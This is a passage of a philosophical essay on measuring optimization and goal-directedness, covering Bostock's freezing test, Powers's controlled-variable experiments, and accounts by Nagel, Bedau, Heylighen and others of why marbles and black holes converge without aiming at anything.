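The mathematics, which Bostock found hard to interpret, is fairly simple close to zero. A small gap in y decays at a rate of 1 when x is frozen, but when x is free, a higher y raises x, which raises y and offsets most of the decay. After 5 units of time, the gap is 37 percent of its original size with x free, compared with 0.7 percent with x frozen, which gives an Op of about −4. The system converges despite x's response, so a test based only on convergence would attribute the convergence to x even though x hinders it.

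The disturbance to the starting value of z briefly raised z in one of the two runs while lowering it in the other. This made Comp negative, and Bostock reports that Op became a complex number. The absolute value in the definition avoids this, but it also hides overshooting, because a controller that turns an error of 1 into −0.5 gets the same score as one that turns it into 0.5. One of the two changes in z also normally has to pass through zero before Comp can change sign, and Op is infinite at that moment.

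With ρ = 28 the system is chaotic. Op fluctuated wildly in Bostock's simulations but mostly drifted downward, which means that the variables were spreading one another out. Contraction theory explains the drift. If x repeats its recorded values, the influences of y and z on each other cancel out in the equation for the distance between two runs, and only the damping terms remain:

rate of change of ½(δy² + δz²) = −δy² − (8/3)δz²

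Here δy and δz are the gaps in y and z. The distance therefore shrinks at a rate of at least 1, however erratic the recorded x is. When x is free, the distance grows at an average rate of about 0.9, so Op must fall by at least 1.9 nats per unit of time in the long run.

The amplification comes from x and y acting on each other, so freezing either one stops it. Convergence when x is frozen therefore doesn't show that x alone is the amplifier. Freezing y instead also makes the other two variables converge, because x then decays toward the recorded y, and z follows.

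In another simulation, Bostock froze x for only the first ten units of time. Op stayed within limits, as expected, because the gaps in both disturbed runs grow at the same average rate once x is unfrozen. Bostock also repeated some calculations with disturbances of 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷. The results mostly agreed, so Op seems to be well defined even in a chaotic system, as long as the disturbance is small enough.

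### Powers's test for the controlled variable

William Powers had developed a similar comparison for studying human behavior more than forty years earlier. In *The Nature of Robots* (1979), he calls it the test for the controlled variable. The experimenter predicts how much a push should change some variable if nothing opposes it, applies the push, and measures the actual change. If the actual change is much smaller than predicted, something must be opposing the push.

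His example is a life-sized statue that hardly tilts when someone pushes it. The experimenter might find an iron rod bracing it from behind, in which case the prediction was wrong because it left out the rod's stiffness. Or the base might tilt against every push by just the right amount. The experimenter then follows the wires from the motors in the base to a black box and looks for whatever the box uses to sense the tilt. Covering a nearby photocell only turns on the floodlights, but when the experimenter disconnects four strain gauges in the base, the push tilts the statue.

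If the experimenter can't find a sensor whose removal ends the resistance, then by Powers's rules the experimenter hasn't shown that a control system exists. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) similarly excludes passive resistance. A nail may hold something in place very well, but it isn't a control system, because a control system uses a source of energy to keep a variable at its reference value, the value the system acts to maintain.

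For cases with continual disturbances, Powers (1989), in *Living Control Systems*, a collection that reprints his 1978 article, gives a stability factor:

S = 1 − √(expected variance / observed variance)

If the expected variance is 400 and the observed variance is 4, the square root of their ratio is 10 and S is −9. The system's behavior stabilizes the variable when S is negative, destabilizes it when S is positive, and does neither when S is zero.

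The strength of the feedback determines how much of a disturbance gets through. Powers describes this strength by the loop gain, which is how much a change in the sensed variable comes back to affect that variable after passing through the system's response. If the loop gain is G and the system has time to settle, a steady push keeps 1/(1 − G) of the effect it would have had with the response frozen. That fraction is Bostock's Comp, so Op is ln(1 − G):

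| Loop gain | Fraction of the effect that remains | Op (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| −30 | 0.03 | 3.43 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.69 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −2.30 |

At a gain of 1 or more, the system never settles and these formulas no longer apply. Powers therefore expected amplifying systems to be rare in nature. Muscles tire and surroundings change, so an animal that relied on a gain of 0.9 would always be close to instability.

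### The tracking experiments

In the 1978 experiments, a practiced subject held a handle that moved a short bar of light up and down a screen. A computer added a slowly varying random disturbance, so the bar's position was always the sum of the handle's position and the disturbance. The subject could see the bar but could not sense the disturbance separately. A typical run lasted a minute.

Powers first asked subjects to keep the bar level with the center of the screen. The bar typically deviated by about 2 percent of the full scale, and the handle's movements nearly mirrored the disturbance. A simulation fitted to the results suggested a loop gain of at least −30 for most practiced subjects. When he asked them to choose another position, they held the bar there just as well. The apparatus was the same, so the person determined where the bar stayed.

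Another experiment used four bars, each with its own disturbance. The handle moved all of them at once, two in one direction and two in the other. Subjects chose one bar and held it steady while the rest wandered. For bars under control, S was typically between −4 and −9. For the others it was close to zero in ten-minute runs, although Powers reports values between −1 and +1 in short ones. (The upper figure must be loose. The sum of two quantities can have at most twice their combined variance, so S can't exceed about 0.29.)

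Covering the chosen bar with a strip of cardboard ended the control, while covering any other bar had no effect. Covering the chosen bar is equivalent to disconnecting the strain gauges in the statue.

Subjects could also control more abstract features of the same display. They could keep two bars level with each other while both moved up and down, or keep three bars in a straight line. Powers counted 16 controllable features, including the positions of the individual bars. A subject could control only one at a time because the handle moved in only one dimension. An experimenter who tested each bar separately might find no control, even though the subject was keeping two of them level with each other. Marken, Mansell and Khatib (2013), in *Motor Control as the Control of Perception*, asked sixteen students to control a shape, a motion or a sequence in an animated display.

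### Variable actions and steady outcomes

In one of the 1978 experiments, Powers asked subjects to move the bar in a slow, regular rhythm. Without a disturbance, the handle and the bar both followed the rhythm, and an observer might have concluded that the subjects were producing a rhythmic hand movement. Once the disturbance began, the subjects kept the bar in rhythm, but they had to move the handle irregularly to do so.

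The pattern is clearest in the correlations. Kennaway obtained similar ones from a very simple simulated controller, whose output changes at 100 times the current error:

| Correlation between | Powers's subjects | Kennaway's controller |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled variable and disturbance | Usually below 0.1 | 0.043 |
| Controlled variable and action | Usually below 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Action and disturbance | Usually above 0.99 in size | −0.999 |

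In the simulation, the disturbance varied about 23 times as much as the controlled variable. The controller's output had to cancel the disturbance, so it varied by about the same amount as the disturbance.

These correlations are almost the reverse of what the causes would suggest. The disturbance can affect the subject's hand only by moving the bar, yet the bar correlates with neither of them. Many methods for inferring causes from data assume that if one variable affects another, the two will be correlated, except in rare cases where several effects happen to cancel. Kennaway argues that these methods fail for control systems, because a control system works by canceling the effects of disturbances. Changing the system's parameters somewhat or collecting more data doesn't make the missing correlations appear.

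Someone who doesn't know about the controller can therefore draw strange conclusions. If a person puts a candle next to a thermostat, the thermostat stays at the same temperature and the rest of the room gets colder. Kennaway imagines an investigator who notices that the furnace produces less heat whenever the candle is there and starts looking for how the furnace detects candles. But the thermostat senses only its own temperature, so it can't distinguish a candle from other sources of heat, such as a crowd of people.

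Powers applies the same analysis to an animal that presses a lever for food. Suppose each pellet takes ten presses and the animal presses 20 times a minute to keep its supply at two pellets a minute. If the experimenter requires 30 presses per pellet, the theory predicts 60 presses a minute and the same amount of food. If each pellet still takes ten presses but the experimenter adds one free pellet a minute, the animal should press only ten times a minute. With two free pellets a minute, it should stop. Powers says observations confirm that animals press faster when each pellet takes more presses and slower when they get free food.

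Steady outcomes can also hide how the system works. Powers changed the connection between the handle and the bar so that the same hand movement had three times as much effect near the edges of the screen as at the center. Most subjects noticed nothing and still kept the bar within about 2 percent, but the relation between the disturbance and their hand movements changed to match the new connection. The shape of that relation came from the equipment, so an experimenter would be wrong to take it for a law of human behavior, even though the test had correctly shown that the subjects were controlling the bar.

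### Which baseline to use

Powers calculates the expected variance by adding the variance that the disturbance would cause to the variance that the handle's actual movements would cause. This sum is how much the bar would vary if the person moved the handle just as much but independently of the disturbance, not how much it would vary if the person did nothing.

Marken's (2014) *Nature of Control*, an online version of the tracking task, uses a simpler baseline, the variation expected in the bar's position if the person had done nothing. Stability is measured as this expected variation divided by the observed variation, so a value of 1 means no control and higher values mean better control.

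Suppose there are two bars, each with a disturbance of variance 200, and the person controls one of them by moving the handle with a variance of about 200:

| | Observed variance | Expected by Powers's method | Expected if the hand stays still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar the person controls | 4 | 400 | 200 |
| Bar the person ignores | 400 | 400 | 200 |

Both baselines show strong control of the first bar. For the ignored bar, Powers's S is 0, while the comparison with a still hand shows that the person has doubled the bar's variance. Both results are correct, because the person's movements are unrelated to the bar's disturbance but still shake the bar. Bostock's method would also give the ignored bar an Op of 0, because a small change to its disturbance wouldn't change the hand's movements.

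Powers's baseline seems better for detecting whether a person is targeting a variable than a baseline in which the hand stays still. With the still-hand baseline, side effects of controlling one variable could make the person seem to be working against another. But the still-hand baseline is the right one for judging whether the person's involvement has made things steadier overall.

None of these baselines requires knowing the target. If someone deliberately keeps the bar 100 pixels to one side, the average distance from the center is large, which suggests poor control. But as Marken points out, the stability measure is still high, because the bar hardly moves.

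These comparisons require knowing what would have disturbed the variable. In the laboratory, the experimenter creates the disturbance, but elsewhere it may include many influences that nobody has measured. Kennaway simulated a case in which the experimenter could measure only 90 percent of the disturbance's variance. The measured disturbance was still about 21 times as variable as the controlled variable, so a comparison of variation would have detected the control easily. The missing 10 percent had a much larger effect on correlations. The sum of the disturbance and the controller's output matches the controlled variable exactly when the whole disturbance is measured, but the correlation between that sum and the controlled variable fell to 0.13 when only the measured part was used.

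The experimenter also has to choose disturbances that the controller is strong and fast enough to handle. If a disturbance overwhelms it, the observed effect will match the prediction, and the test will not detect any control.

### Perfect cancellation

If a thermostat removes the entire error in one step, the disturbance has no effect on the outcome, so Comp is 0 and Op is infinite. S becomes infinitely negative if the observed variance is zero. In practice, the experimenter can only report a lower limit on Op. If a thermometer that can detect a hundredth of a degree shows no change after a one-degree push, Op is at least about 4.6 nats.

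An Op value means little unless it comes with the time allowed and the kind of disturbance. Even an imperfect controller can reach any Op if the experimenter waits long enough. The thermostat that removes a tenth of the error at each step gains about 0.105 nats per step. Kennaway's simulated controller would reach 100 nats one second after a single lasting push, but it reaches only 3.1 nats against disturbances that never stop, where it reduces variation by a factor of 23.

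If a disturbance wouldn't have affected the outcome even with A frozen, the bottom of the ratio is zero. If the top is also zero, Comp is undefined, and the comparison doesn't show whether A would have responded to a disturbance that mattered.

### Backups

Suppose a room has a main thermostat and a backup that takes over only if the main one fails to respond, and each can remove a tenth of the error per step. Freezing one or both gives the following results after ten steps:

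| What the experimenter freezes | Effect of a one-degree push if nothing is frozen | Effect with the part frozen | Op (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main thermostat | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Backup | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Both | 0.35 | 1 | 1.05 |

The main thermostat does all the temperature control in the undisturbed system, but it scores zero. Filan's Frankfurt-style counterexamples work similarly. Freezing the parts at the same time reveals the control, but the experimenter has to know about the backup first, and a system with many parts has a huge number of combinations to try.

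A slow backup is easier to discover. In the statue example, the experimenter disconnects the strain gauges, and once the statue is tilting noticeably, a groundskeeper arrests the experimenter. Powers remarks that the groundskeeper may be another control system for the same variable.

### No separable part

Bostock's method assumes that there is a part to freeze. The one-variable rule next x = 0.5x shows how much depends on this. Someone could describe it as a quantity that would stay as it is, plus a correction u:

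next x = x + u, where u = −0.5x

If u is frozen at its recorded values, a gap between two runs never shrinks. With u free, it shrinks to 1/32 of its size in five steps, so u has an Op of 3.47 nats. But someone else could write the same rule as

next x = u, where u = 0.5x

Freezing this u removes the gap at the first step, because the next x then depends only on the recorded values. Comp is then infinite and Op is negative infinity. Both descriptions give the same trajectories, but u counts as a strong stabilizer under one and an unlimited amplifier under the other.

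For the heated room, the physical arrangement determines which description to use, because the thermostat is a separate box on the wall. An experimenter can disconnect it from the furnace and run the furnace from a recording. Flint's tree has no separate controller, so holding its response to damage fixed would mean holding nearly the whole tree fixed.

For a real ball in a valley, nobody can hold the slope's force at its recorded values while the ball is somewhere else. In a simulation this is possible, and the slope would then get a positive Op for returning the ball to the bottom, just as the thermostat does for returning the room to 20 degrees.

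## Systems that converge without aiming at anything

A marble sliding down the side of a bowl of syrup and a room with a simple thermostat can follow the same rule. If the marble's distance from the bottom, x, halves every second, and the difference between the room's temperature and the thermostat's setting, also x, halves every minute, both follow next x = 0.5x. Any measure calculated from x alone gives them the same score, but most people would say that only the thermostat is steering toward anything.

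Marbles, pendulums and many other things that nobody considers goal-directed pass the tests that philosophers and cyberneticists have proposed. The philosopher Mark Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. A test that excludes these things needs a condition about something other than trajectories, such as the system's parts, its energy supply or the benefit it provides.

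### What passes, and by which measures

Like Flint's ball in a valley, a marble in a bowl has a basin of attraction and a small target set. The entropy of its position falls to zero, and its long-run Lyapunov exponent is negative. It converges less reliably when its surroundings change. If someone tilts the bowl, the marble settles nearer to one side and stays there until the bowl is level again.

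Chemicals in a sealed flask behave similarly. Suppose that, per gram, substance A turns into B twice as fast as B turns back into A. A flask holding 90 grams then ends up with 30 grams of A and 60 of B, whatever the mixture was at the start. If someone adds 30 grams of A, 20 grams turn into B, and the flask settles at 40 grams of A and 80 of B, which restores the original ratio but not the original amounts.

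The flask even scores well when an experimenter disables part of it. Suppose the reaction can't run without a catalyst, and the experimenter removes the catalyst just before adding the 30 grams. The amount of A then rises by 30 grams instead of 10, so by Bostock's measure the reaction has an Op of ln 3, or 1.1 nats. Powers's test would exclude the flask, because nothing in it senses how much A there is. Under Flint's definition, the answer depends on what counts as a state. The target set is small if the states are amounts of A and B, but not if they are complete arrangements of the molecules, since nearly all possible arrangements are close to equilibrium. The same is true of a metal bar whose temperature evens out, an example a commenter raised under *The ground of optimization*.

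The black hole, which Flint accepted as an optimizing system, was originally Ramana Kumar's example. Its basin includes only matter that moves slowly enough or that something slows down, because stars can circle a black hole for billions of years, as satellites circle the Earth. If two clouds of gas fall in one behind the other, the gap between them may grow on the way, because the hole pulls harder on the nearer one, but both end up inside. If someone moves one of the clouds, it still falls in, whether or not the hole is forced to behave as it did before the move. Both changes in Bostock's ratio are then zero, so the measure is undefined.

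Heylighen (2014), in *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation*, describes death as an attractor and the only true equilibrium state for a living organism. As an organism ages, changes become harder to undo and it can recover from a smaller range of disturbances. He adds that one could regard death and fossilization as the self-organization of a structured piece of rock. Whether a person is alive 130 years after birth is an outcome that no perturbation has changed so far.

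| System | Many starts, small target set | Gaps between runs | Entropy | Disabling a part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | Yes | Shrink | Falls, for position | No part to disable, except in a simulation |
| Chemicals in a flask | Yes, for the ratio | Shrink, for the ratio | Falls, for the ratio | Ends the compensation |
| Black hole | Yes, for slow matter nearby | May grow, then vanish | Falls, for the matter's location | Makes no difference |
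| Death | Yes | Shrink, for example in body temperature | Falls, for alive or dead | Usually brings death sooner |

Death is the only case in which the last column gives clear evidence against targeting. An animal dies sooner if its kidneys stop responding to disturbances, so the kidneys were keeping it away from death, the attractor.

### Nagel's independence condition

Besides plasticity, Ernest Nagel looked for persistence, a system's capacity to adjust when something threatens to keep it from its goal. A marble has both. Nagel conceded that if every system with both properties counted as goal-directed, the term would apply to nearly every process and would be superfluous. He therefore required the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be independent, so that within certain limits any value of one can occur with any value of the others.

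Bedau illustrates this with the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 percent. The kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, and each can work quickly or slowly regardless of the other. In a simple pendulum, by contrast, the position of the bob determines the force that pulls it back.

Nagel didn't make clear which variables had to be independent. Bedau tries several readings and finds a problem with each:

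| What the reading requires | What it gets right | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Any two independent variables | Excludes the marble and the simple pendulum | Includes a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature |
| Two independent restoring forces | Excludes the rubber-band pendulum | Includes a steel bob that gravity and a magnet both pull back |
| Independent restoring forces that also coordinate | Excludes the magnetic pendulum | Excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond only to the blood |
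| Restoring forces independent of deflecting forces | Excludes all these pendulums | Excludes working controllers, whose responses match the disturbances |
| The same, apart from any balance the system itself creates | Includes a steam engine with a governor | Includes the marble |

The bottom row is Nagel's own revision. A Watt governor has spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and reduce the flow of steam. If someone unhitches the governor from the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, so the balance between them came from the connection. Bedau replies that shattering a bowl also ends the balance between the forces on a marble. A defender of Nagel might object that this destroys a part, whereas unhitching a governor leaves both machines intact. But lifting the marble out also leaves both parts intact, and the marble's position then no longer depends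 on the shape of the bowl.

Requiring a complicated causal connection doesn't help either, because a pendulum can be made very complicated and still be a pendulum. Bedau imagines hanging one pendulum from another, adding an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and letting the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge control the length of the rubber band.

Freezing a part separates some of these cases better than counting variables does. Suppose someone drinks a liter of water while the kidneys and muscles are forced to repeat what they did on an ordinary day. The blood stays diluted. If someone pushes the steel bob while the electromagnet repeats its recorded current, the bob returns anyway. Both systems converge when nothing is frozen, but they differ in whether a part changes what it does in response to the disturbance. This test doesn't fully defend Nagel's account, though.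 The experimenter has to freeze the magnet's current rather than its pull, and the reaction in the flask still passes the test because its rate changes when someone adds A.

### Benefit instead of complexity

Bedau concludes that the marble isn't goal-directed because its behavior lacks value, not because it lacks complexity. Its return to the bottom of the bowl doesn't normally benefit anyone or anything, whereas a woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker. He imagines a creature that keeps its balance using a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ. The object moves exactly as the marble did, but the organ has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system.

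Many aquatic invertebrates have such an organ, the statocyst, a small sac in which a mineral grain rests on sensory hairs. When the animal tilts, the grain moves to the new low point, like a marble in a bowl. The grain is useful as a sensor because it does not compensate for the tilt, which the rest of the animal then corrects.

A beneficiary, in Bedau's sense, must have interests that don't depend on what anyone else wants. Water is good for a plant, but nothing is good or bad for the vortex in a draining bathtub, even though it also needs a continual supply of water. His condition excludes the black hole, which benefits nothing, and usually excludes death. A moth that keeps flying back to a candle is a harder case, because it seems to be steering toward something that kills it. Bedau could answer that the moth's way of steering is usually good for it.

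In this account, only the added condition distinguishes the marble from the organ, because the marble's trajectories are the same in both. An experimenter who perturbed the marble and recorded where it stopped would learn nothing about whether it was part of a goal-directed system.

### Attractors that need energy

Heylighen instead requires the attractor to be far from equilibrium, which means the system can stay there only while energy keeps flowing through it. A room at 20 degrees in winter cools when the furnace runs out of fuel, but a marble needs no energy to stay at the bottom of its bowl. The Principia Cybernetica Web makes the same distinction between systems that return to a stable state without doing any work and those that must act to maintain a state that wouldn't otherwise last. Passive protection isn't enough to maintain such a state. Heylighen points out that fur dampens changes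 in temperature but can't by itself keep an animal warmer than its surroundings, and that a reservoir can't supply water where it never rains.

He argues that attractors explain four traditional signs of goal-directedness. Three follow almost immediately from the definition of a basin:

- Equifinality, meaning that different starts lead to the same result, is what it means for all those starts to be in one basin.
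- Persistence follows because a perturbed system that is still in the basin is in the same position as one that started there.
- Plasticity follows because the system reaches the attractor from all these states, and so by different paths.

Convergence to an attractor can explain concerted action, in which several parts contribute to one result. An attractor is a set of states of the whole system, so a system that approaches it must bring all its variables to values that fit together, even if a perturbation affected only one of them.

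None of this reasoning involves energy. The chemicals in the flask are equifinal, persistent and plastic, and the amounts of A and B change together until they reach the right ratio. The attractor therefore explains all four signs, and only the energy condition excludes the flask and the marble. According to Cool and colleagues, Heylighen justifies this condition by saying that we wouldn't intuitively see a ball returning to the bottom of a bowl as goal-directed. Okasha doubted that anyone was entitled to treat this kind of judgment as data.

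The condition excludes the marble, the flask and death, but it lets in other things that don't seem to aim at anything. The bathtub vortex needs a steady flow of water. With weaker heating than Lorenz used, his layer of fluid settles into steady rolls and returns to them after a disturbance, as long as the heating from below continues. *A Matter of Time* makes a related objection to treating the restoration of an attractor as sufficient for agency. Flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all show stable or recurrent behavior, but the standards they maintain have different origins. A designer or user sets a thermostat's standard, while a cell continually rebuilds the structures that keep it alive. Some people don't consider hurricanes a counterexample. The John Templeton Foundation, which funds research in this area, lists them among goal-directed physical systems.

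The condition can also exclude too much. The bottom of Flint's valley is an equilibrium, since the ball will stay there without help, but the robot that lifts the ball over a barrier is clearly trying to get it there. Heylighen could apply the condition to the whole system, which meets it because the robot uses energy. But then an ordinary ball with a lit candle taped to it would also meet the condition, unless the energy has to power the response to disturbances.

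Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, illustrate what such a response adds by contrasting a leaf, which goes wherever the wind blows it, with a sailor, who can zigzag against the wind while using it for power. They also try to show how goals could emerge from chemical reactions, treating a substance's continued presence as its goal. They count reactions that consume the substance as perturbations and reactions that produce it as actions.

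Their formal definition of self-maintenance is broader than the energy condition. It requires that all the reactions in a set can run with no net loss of any substance. The flask of A and B satisfies this, since any A that turns into B can turn back. Yet they say at the outset that a goal is not a natural equilibrium like that of a ball at the bottom of a pit. To exclude the flask, they would have to add the energy condition separately.

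### A world without energy

Cool and colleagues object that the energy condition excludes the patterns in Lenia, a simulated world. The patterns meet many of the traditional criteria for goal-directedness, but Lenia's rules don't explicitly represent energy. The researchers suggest that a pattern's goal may be to persist in a recognizable form. More generally, they worry that the condition could exclude any system that handles energy in an unfamiliar way, however rich its behavior.

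This is a counterexample only for someone who already thinks the patterns have goals, and the researchers say only that they perhaps do. But simulations do raise a problem for Heylighen. The condition doesn't separate a simulated thermostat without an energy variable from a simulated marble, although the difference between them seems to be the same as in the physical world. If we look only at the simulated world, both fail the condition, and if we count the computer's electricity, both pass.

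Cool and colleagues suggest instead that the geometry of attractors and basins might be enough to measure goal-directedness. They focus on free variables, which are ways a system can change while staying on its attractor, such as a Lenia pattern's heading. In the experiments, some patterns turned away from regions that could have destroyed them. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a pattern's heading is free to change and that disturbances to its shape tend to change it.

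A marble in a ring-shaped gutter has similar features. It always comes to rest at the bottom of the gutter, but a push can leave it farther along the ring. It doesn't tend to move away from danger, though, and Cool and colleagues note that their patterns could have turned in a different direction. They would probably accept that the marble has some place on their scale, since they want one that includes both a ball in a bowl and a human being. They leave open whether basin geometry can provide such a scale. Their proposal relies more on convergence than the other accounts do, partly because it doesn't try to exclude anything.

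### Guidance by a surrounding field

Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology’s false dilemma*, hold that something is goal-directed if a larger physical structure, which they call a field, surrounds and directs it. A bacterium in a pond, for example, moves toward higher concentrations of a nutrient. It can start anywhere in the gradient because the gradient surrounds it, and if it bumps into a grain of sand, the gradient is still there to guide it afterward. They therefore treat persistence and plasticity as signs of goal-directedness, and the field explains both.

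This account separates guidance from collisions. When one billiard ball hits another, the two are about the same size, so neither is guiding the other. The account also gives a reason to exclude death, although Babcock and McShea don't discuss this. People die from infections, falls and strokes, and no single field directs them all toward the same end.

However, they count gravity as a guiding field, which directs a billiard ball into the pocket beneath it and smaller bodies toward the center of a larger one. By that standard, the marble is guided to the bottom of its bowl, and matter is guided into a black hole. They also count an advertising campaign as a field, as well as the hormones circulating in an animal, which direct its organs from within. If almost anything larger than a system can count as its field, requiring a field doesn't exclude many systems.

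Babcock and McShea argue that the guidance must come from outside, because nothing inside the bacterium contains information about where the nutrient is. That is true, but the bacterium also has to respond to the gradient. Many bacteria swim in straight runs, tumble into random new directions, and make the runs longer when the nutrient concentration is rising. If an experimenter moved a bacterium to the other side of the food and made it repeat its recorded runs, it would no longer head toward the food. A marble has no such internal response that an experimenter could switch off, so the presence of a field doesn't capture the difference between the two.

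Their notion of freedom comes closer to this difference. They think that words like "aim" and "try" make sense only if failure is possible. Most acorns, for example, feed squirrels instead of growing into oaks. In their view, a goal-directed thing is free to the extent that something other than the field moves it. This can be a collision or another field, as when the wind blows a floating beach ball up a river. The bacterium has a further kind of freedom that the beach ball lacks, because the causes of its tumbling are inside it. But they don't require this further kind for goal-directedness.

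### Obstacles and adversaries

One could also keep the convergence test and make the perturbations harder. An inverted jar is enough to stop William James's bubbles, which already suggests this approach. Marvin Minsky makes a similar comparison in section 7.9, "Intentions," of *The Society of Mind*. A ball rolling down a slope seems to try to get around whatever is in its way. Builder, a mechanism that stacks blocks into a tower, takes its blocks back when someone removes them and rebuilds the tower when someone knocks it down. Builder seems smarter because it overcomes more complicated obstacles. But Minsky thinks that once we know how Builder works, it turns out not to be so different from the ball.

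A commenter on Flint's essay attributed a more systematic version to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which the more types of perturbation a system withstands, including random and adversarial ones, the more of an agent it is. Adversarial perturbations can be much harder to withstand than random ones. Random pushes of up to 2 in either direction dislodge Tedrake's one-variable system half the time, but an adversary who can choose the push will dislodge it every time.

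Requiring resistance to adversaries excludes the marble, because a small wall can keep it from reaching the bottom. But the black hole passes easily, since no wall can hold back matter falling into it and no adversary we know of could push it aside. Death passes too, because no doctor has yet been able to prevent it indefinitely. A lion, however, is certainly trying to catch the gazelle but fails more often than not, as Babcock and McShea mention. Resistance to adversaries is partly a measure of strength, and some of the strongest things in nature aren't aiming at anything.

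To separate strength from steering, one has to look at how a system withstands its perturbations. A longer form of Ashby's law, which Heylighen uses, makes the distinction explicit:

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(A) + H(A|D) − B

H(E) is the variety that remains in the variables the system needs to keep steady, H(D) is the variety of disturbances, and H(A) is the variety of actions. H(A|D) measures how uncertain the action is once the disturbance is known, so it is high when the system lacks information about which action fits. B is passive buffering.

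Heylighen's example is a snakebite. Suppose there are eight equally likely kinds of snake, each with its own antidote, so H(D) is 3 bits. A hiker who carries all eight antidotes and recognizes the snake has an H(A) of 3 and an H(A|D) of 0, so H(E) can be zero. If the hiker picks an antidote at random, H(A|D) is also 3, and the minimum H(E) rises to 3 bits. Boots that stop every bite supply 3 bits of buffering, so H(E) can be zero even without antidotes or knowledge.

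A hiker in boots and a hiker who recognizes snakes and picks the right antidote both survive every kind of bite, so a test that counts survivors doesn't distinguish them. They differ in the mutual information between disturbance and action, H(A) − H(A|D), which is 3 bits for the hiker who chooses antidotes and zero for the one in boots. Boots are a buffer, since they protect the hiker without any change in action, and a black hole's resistance to disturbance is all buffering too. A longer list of perturbations helps mainly because it is hard to buffer against everything, so a system that withstands a varied list usually has to respond in different ways. If a system can buffer against nearly everything, withstanding the list is not evidence that it responds this way.

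The result depends on how one describes the system, as it does with freezing a part. If the slope's push on the marble counts as an action, that action carries plenty of information about the disturbance.

### The demand for learning

Kosoy's criticism of Flint suggests a stricter requirement, under which a system should be able to reach its target in many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. A thermostat with a fixed set of responses might fail if someone reversed the wires to its furnace, but a person would eventually notice that the controls were backward.

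The marble still meets the literal requirement. It will reach the bottom of any of a thousand differently shaped bowls, although nothing in it represents the shape of the bowl. Also requiring the system to improve with experience would exclude the marble, but not a bare hillside. Rain running down the hillside cuts channels, and later rain follows them and reaches the valley sooner. The channels are a record of past runs that makes later runs more efficient, even though the hillside isn't aiming to drain itself.

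Learning is therefore not sufficient for targeting, at least if any lasting improvement counts as learning. It doesn't seem necessary either. A thermostat never learns, and a tree that has been cut down can regrow without practice. It makes sense to exclude such systems from a definition of agents, but many systems steer without learning. Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, connects dynamical systems with learning in networks, but presents this as a useful perspective on agency rather than a strict definition.

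When the requirement excludes a converging system, it is usually because the system does not learn. A marble and a person who has figured out some unfamiliar controls may both reach their targets every time. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to change the environment so that the old responses fail, then see whether each finds new ones.

### Accepting every attractor

Some researchers see no need to exclude the marble. *Defining optimization* accepts attractors as optimizers, but calls them boring. People care about optimization partly because it is unusual, surprising or impressive, and a very simple system with an attractor is none of these. On this view, the more interesting optimizers are agents, and a definition should say what makes them different. Flint similarly places the ball in the valley at the weak end of a scale.

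Placing systems on a scale answers Nagel's complaint that the term would be superfluous if it applied to nearly everything. Nearly everything has a temperature, too, and the concept is still useful because temperatures differ. But the candidate measures rank systems differently. A black hole ranks far above a woodpecker in robustness but would rank below it in retargetability, since a small change to a woodpecker can send it after different food.

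Ranking systems by how surprising or interesting they are would make the result depend on the observer. Bedau argues against a similar proposal, that an equilibrium system is goal-directed only if people take an interest in its goal. This would mean that no system was goal-directed before there were people, and that organisms nobody ever discovers have no goals. Caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl also doesn't give the marble a goal. These objections don't apply to a scale based on measurable properties such as the information in a system's responses.

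Bedau's other objection is harder to avoid. A malfunctioning system often converges on the wrong state. If a furnace breaks down in winter, the room converges on the temperature outside. Someone who accepts every attractor as a target can call the room a dull optimizer for the outdoor temperature, and that description fits what the room does. But to say that the heating has failed, they need a target that doesn't come from the room's attractor, such as the thermostat setting.

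## Systems that aim at something without converging

When a furnace breaks down, the room converges on a temperature that nobody wanted. Conversely, outcomes can scatter even when a system is clearly aiming at something, as with the overshooting machine and the patient spilling the glass of water. Both of those are malfunctioning, but the outcomes of a system that works properly can also scatter if its goal has no upper limit, if it gains by being unpredictable, or if circumstances keep it from ever reaching its goal.

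### Goals with no upper limit

Flint takes the target set of a person trying to make money to be the states in which their bank balance is high, although he notes that the balance has no upper limit. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a target state, which an agent tries to bring about, such as eating an ice cream, from a success metric, which is a magnitude the agent uses to represent how valuable a state is. Someone who wants to be as rich as possible has a success metric but no target state at which to stop.

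Suppose two investors each want as much money as possible and earn 50 percent a year. One starts with $1,000 and the other with $2,000. Their wealth follows the one-variable rule with a = 1.5, so after five years they have about $7,600 and $15,200. The gap has grown from $1,000 to about $7,600, so the rule is an amplifier if the outcome variable is x. But if the goal is to exceed $5,000, both have reached it.

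Every start above about 0.66, including 1 and 2, is therefore in the basin of the target set "beyond 5". With ten steps instead of five, the basin includes every start above about 0.09. So as the number of steps grows, the rule brings more starts into the target set while driving their outcomes farther apart.

For someone who always wants more, a better outcome variable than a threshold might be how far the person falls short of the best result still possible. If a thief takes half of an investor's money in the second year, the final amount is halved. But if the investor keeps the rest in the best available investment, the shortfall is zero with or without the theft. The same variable works for a driver who wants to go as fast as possible and meets a steep hill.

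The drawback is that the experimenter has to know what was possible. An unpaid debt at 50 percent interest also grows as fast as it can, because it has no alternative, and nobody thinks it is trying to grow. The experimenter can tell the debt from an investor only by adding another option. If another bank offers 60 percent, the investor moves the money, while the debt keeps growing at 50 percent.

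### Deliberate randomness

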